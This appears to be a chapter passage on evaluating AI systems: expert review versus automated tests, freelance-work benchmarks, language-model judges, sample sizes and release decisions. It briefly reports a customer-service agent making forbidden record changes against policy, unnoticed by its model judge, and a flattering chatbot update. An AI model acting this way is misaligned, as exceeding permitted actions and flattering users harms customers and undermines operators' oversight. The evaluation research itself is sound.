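Annotators took a median of 15.2 minutes per conversation to answer the final set of yes-or-no questions, 19.9 minutes to rate every reply on several scales, and 2.8 minutes to rate the conversation as a whole. Finch and colleagues recommend the quick overall rating for general quality and the narrow questions for finding particular weaknesses. Most of the signs of stupid behaviour described earlier are easy to turn into yes-or-no questions. For example, an annotator can check whether an assistant repeated an action that had just failed, and doesn't need to decide whether the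 behaviour deserved a 3 or a 4.

### Code that passes its tests

Expert review is most useful when a quick test covers only part of what makes a piece of work good. Software is the best-studied example. Programmers can test whether code produces the right results, but a project also needs code that other people can read and maintain.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares the two kinds of judgment on the same code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had taken people an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent's code passed all of the original programmers' tests, which the agent couldn't see, 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points.

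METR staff then read 15 of the agent's solutions, and none was ready to go into the project. Only four had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main function that the original tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need another 26 minutes on average to finish each of the four, about a third of the time people had taken to do the whole task. So the agent had done useful work, but the pass rate overstated how much of it was complete.

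That study was small, and its reviewers did not maintain the projects. METR (2026) later recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. They came from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, and reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. The changes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

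METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so some of their rejections of AI code must reflect taste or inconsistency. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still about 24 points lower on average than the automatic ones. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass the tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, but others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem.

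The adjustment is uncertain, because a rate based on 47 changes could easily be off by 13 points. If the true rate for human code is 55%, the adjusted score for the model in the example above is 62%, and if it is 81%, the adjusted score is 42%. METR's published margins don't include this uncertainty. The agents also had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and try again. Newer models may do better, so the exact size of the gap matters less than the tests' failure to reveal it.

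Automatic tests can also score a system too low. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR looked for such cases on 27 problems and found one.

### Judging whole freelance jobs

Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes a benchmark of the same name that applies expert review to 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work. An agent receives the client's instructions and files and must deliver the finished product. Human evaluators compare it with what a paid professional delivered, and the agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good.

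The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Better models explain only part of the rise. For the summer results, the Center for AI Safety also gave agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. The score therefore measures the whole system, and a company using the same model with poorer tools shouldn't expect the same results.

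The evaluators look at the complete delivery, which can reveal problems that a glance would miss. One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture supposedly showed was malformed. A client who looked only at the picture might not have noticed the problem until the builders needed measurements.

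A client can't tell from a score of 41.3% which projects an agent will do well. Project length doesn't predict this either, since the Center for AI Safety found that agents did not fail more often on projects that had taken people longer. The standard also depends on the employer. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group, tried six models on tasks from its own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, not even the two at the top of its index of AI capabilities.

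### Language models as judges

Reading thousands of conversations takes people a long time, so many teams use a language model as a judge to read each transcript and give a verdict or a score. That score is another proxy, so a team needs to know how well it matches the human judgment it replaces.

Consistency is a poor guide to whether a judge is right. Im had GPT-4.1-mini judge each customer service conversation twice, and it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But its verdict matched the comparison of records only 56.2% of the time, mostly because it approved conversations in which the agent had left the records wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a study of about 541,000 judgments by language models, set out to test whether a judge can be highly consistent and still prefer an answer because of its position. A judge with that bias would make the same mistake every time, so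 repeating the test wouldn't reveal it.

Human readers in Im's study confirmed that the agent had made a forbidden change in 11 conversations. The judge approved all 11, even when given the policy document. The strongest judge approved six without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11, but it also rejected most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly. It would have looked excellent if tested only on bad conversations.

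Im also tried a simple rule that asks whether the task called for a change and whether the agent made one. It caught all 11, but it was bound to, because Im counted a case only if the agent had made an unexpected change. Agreement with the human readers' overall verdicts is more informative. It was 66% for the rule, 50% for the original judge, and 77% for the comparison of records. For faults that leave a trace in a database, a simple program may therefore be better than a model that reads the conversation.

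Newer judges with more precise instructions can do much better. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 used detailed criteria to check how agents had carried out 50 tasks. It agreed with a human on 96% of 941 decisions, and two runs of the judge disagreed with each other about as often as either disagreed with the human. Detailed criteria probably help, but the judge was also a much stronger model than GPT-4.1-mini, so we can't tell from the two studies which difference mattered more.

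Agreement with experts also means less when the experts disagree. *InsightPro* (2026) had three experts and several models score 72 research ideas. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated at 0.59 with the experts' scores, slightly higher than the 0.57 between experts. This makes the model about as good a judge as another expert, but adding another expert would still leave plenty of doubt about which ideas were good.

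A judge that works for today's system may fail on the next one. The Center for AI Safety built a judge that opened and inspected the files from a freelance project. They adjusted it until its average score for four older models matched the human result of about 3%, but it then scored newer models far too high.

| Model | Human evaluators | Automatic judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
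| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a team could use it to choose between versions, but a client couldn't use it to find out how often the work would be acceptable. The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that judging the work requires skill with professional software, which the judge lacks as much as the agents do. To catch the fake bathroom picture, for example, the judge would have to open the 3D model and look at it.

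A team can correct for some of these errors by having people check a random sample of the judge's verdicts. Suppose a judge approves 950 of 1,000 conversations and rejects 50. People read 100 of the approved ones and find 10 bad, then read all the rejected ones and find 30 bad. The estimated number of bad conversations is

950 × 0.10 + 30 = 125

or 12.5%, instead of the 5% that the judge reported. If people had read only the rejected conversations, as a busy team might, they would have concluded that the judge was too strict.

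### Monitoring after release

Some faults appear only in the released product, as Claude's routing errors did. Testing with the public has another advantage, according to Smith and colleagues, because people who choose to talk to a chatbot have more natural conversations than people paid to do it. Researchers can then use the length of conversations, or how many users return, as a sign of interest. But these measures are also proxies. Someone may spend a long time with an assistant because it keeps misunderstanding them, and a person who solves a problem in one message may have no reason to come back that day.

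Monitoring works best when it doesn't depend on users to report problems, since BlenderBot 3's users reported few of its bad messages. A team can read a random sample of live conversations each week, if its privacy rules allow this, and run a fixed set of tasks through the servers that customers use. Both give the team a baseline, so it can tell a real decline from the usual complaints.

### How many conversations are enough

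A team that has watched a system do well in 100 conversations knows less than it may think. If a share p of n randomly chosen conversations are good, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If 50 out of 100 conversations are good, the 95% margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. If 90 are good, it is about six points. Comparing two versions is harder because both results are uncertain. If each version has 100 conversations and about half are good, the margin on the difference is about 14 points. To halve a margin, the team needs four times as many conversations. Giving both versions the same tasks may also reduce the margin, because a difficult task then counts against both.

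Small differences in average ratings also take many conversations to detect. Finch and colleagues calculate that 100 conversations per bot give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 points on a five-point scale, if ratings have a standard deviation of 1. Detecting a difference of 0.2 points with the same probability would take about 400 conversations per bot.

Rare faults require far more. If a fault occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing none in n conversations is

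(1 − p)ⁿ

A test of 100 conversations has a 90% chance of missing a fault that affects one conversation in a thousand. With 3,000 conversations, that chance falls to about 5% (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). A team therefore needs about 3,000 conversations without the fault before it can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand. If it finds one case, it needs about 4,700 conversations in total to say the same.

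Reading 3,000 conversations at 2.8 minutes each takes 140 hours, so teams have to automate most of the search for rare faults. If the automatic check misses half the faults, the number needed doubles to 6,000 conversations.

The calculation also assumes that the conversations are independent. Im's 2,160 conversations covered only 90 tasks, each repeated 24 times with different models and settings, and an agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. Im allowed for this and got a margin of about 6.5 points on the 56.2% agreement, compared with about 2 points if the conversations had been independent. The 2,160 conversations therefore gave only about as much precision as 220 independent ones. Rerunning the same 50 test questions every night likewise adds less information than running new ones.

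### What component scores are good for

A test of the whole system can show that it fails 40% of the time without showing what to fix. Component scores are still useful for finding the problem, even though we can't judge the whole system by them.

Feedback on components can also improve a system more than general complaints do. Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022), in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, asked people who were chatting with BlenderBot 2 to help improve it. Initially, 33.2% of its replies were good. Training on free-form comments about what was wrong raised this to 37.0%, and training on feedback about individual modules raised it to 42.0%, though most replies were still bad. A likely reason for the difference is that the query module can learn directly from a better search query, while a comment such as "that's not what I asked" doesn't show whether the search or the reply was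 at fault.

To find the component at fault, a team can have people correct one component's output and then run the rest of the system on the corrected version. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) did this in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* with a system that captions photographs. One component identified what was in the picture, another wrote possible captions, and a third chose the best. The researchers had people correct each component's output in turn and measured how much the final captions improved.

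Suppose a voice assistant fails 40 of 100 requests. It fails 30 if only the transcripts are corrected, 15 if only the output of the understanding component is corrected, and 38 if only the replies are corrected. The understanding component is the best place to start, because correcting it prevents the most failures. A real repair won't be perfect, though, so it will probably leave more than 15 failures. If some requests fail because of two components, correcting both may prevent more or fewer failures than the sum of the separate gains.

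A record of what passed between components can be equally useful. Im added safeguards that checked each change before the agent made it, but they didn't significantly reduce the number of forbidden changes. The overall score could show only that the safeguards hadn't helped. The records suggested that this was because the summary sent to the checking component left out details such as the status of an order and whether the customer had proved who they were. Without this evidence, the checker rejected valid requests.

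### Deciding whether to release

These methods fit together in a release decision if each has a definite job. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Before testing, write down what the system is for, who will use it, and which faults would stop the release. Set a maximum rate for each fault, because the limit determines how many conversations the test needs.
2. Test the components and reject versions that are clearly broken. Good component scores only allow a version to go on to the next step.
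3. Run the old and new versions on the same whole tasks, using the servers, instructions and default settings that customers will have. Check the results with a program where possible, and have people check a sample of any verdicts from a language model.
4. Have people hold long conversations with both versions, and have experts review finished work. Hide which version is which, and ask narrow questions as well as for an overall opinion.
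5. Release the new version to a small share of users, with a date for the decision and a quick way to go back. Read a random sample of their conversations besides counting their reactions.
6. Keep testing after the full release. Add a test for each new fault, but also keep some tasks that nobody has used to improve the system.

The scores and the experts will sometimes disagree, as they did before OpenAI launched the flattering GPT-4o update. It is better to pause and turn the experts' unease into something the team can check than to average the two, which would hide the disagreement. For example, an expert who thinks the new version is worse could read 20 pairs of replies, one from each version, without knowing which is which, then pick the worse reply in each pair and mark what is wrong with it. Someone guessing would have only about a 2% chance of picking the new version as worse in 15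 or more pairs.

If the expert passes this test, other people should look at the marked passages, since the expert may simply recognise the new version's style and dislike it. If they see the same fault, the team can write a test for it and find out how common it is. If nobody can find the fault again, the decision to release should depend on how much harm it could do. A vague worry about the length of replies shouldn't hold up a release for long, but a worry that the system encourages people in a crisis should, because a trial with real users could hurt somebody before it settled the question.

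The main objection to giving experts this much influence is that their impressions are biased and hard to audit. An expert may remember one terrible reply and forget 50 good ones, or may prefer a familiar style. A manager who wants to delay a rival team's product could say that it "feels wrong", and nobody could prove otherwise. An outsider can at least rerun the test that produced a score.

The evidence partly supports this objection. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the changes written by humans that their projects had already accepted. In about a quarter of conversations, Im's two readers disagreed about whether the agent had followed the policy, even after meeting to agree on the criteria. The readers were Im and someone from the same organisation, so people with less in common might have disagreed more.

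But a team can measure and reduce these weaknesses. It can mix in work of known quality, as METR did, to see how often reviewers reject good work. Reviewers can write down their verdicts before they talk to each other and cite the passage that led to each one. If the team keeps those records, an outsider can read the same passage and disagree. Automatic scores depend on judgment too, because somebody chose the test questions and decided which answers were right, often without recording the reasons.

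Experts may still share a blind spot. People who build chatbots all day may not notice what would confuse a first-time user, and hiding the version names won't fix this. The team should therefore include some reviewers from outside the company who resemble the product's intended users. It should also check later whether the experts' warnings came true. If the warnings are no more accurate than chance over many releases, the team has good reason to give them less weight.
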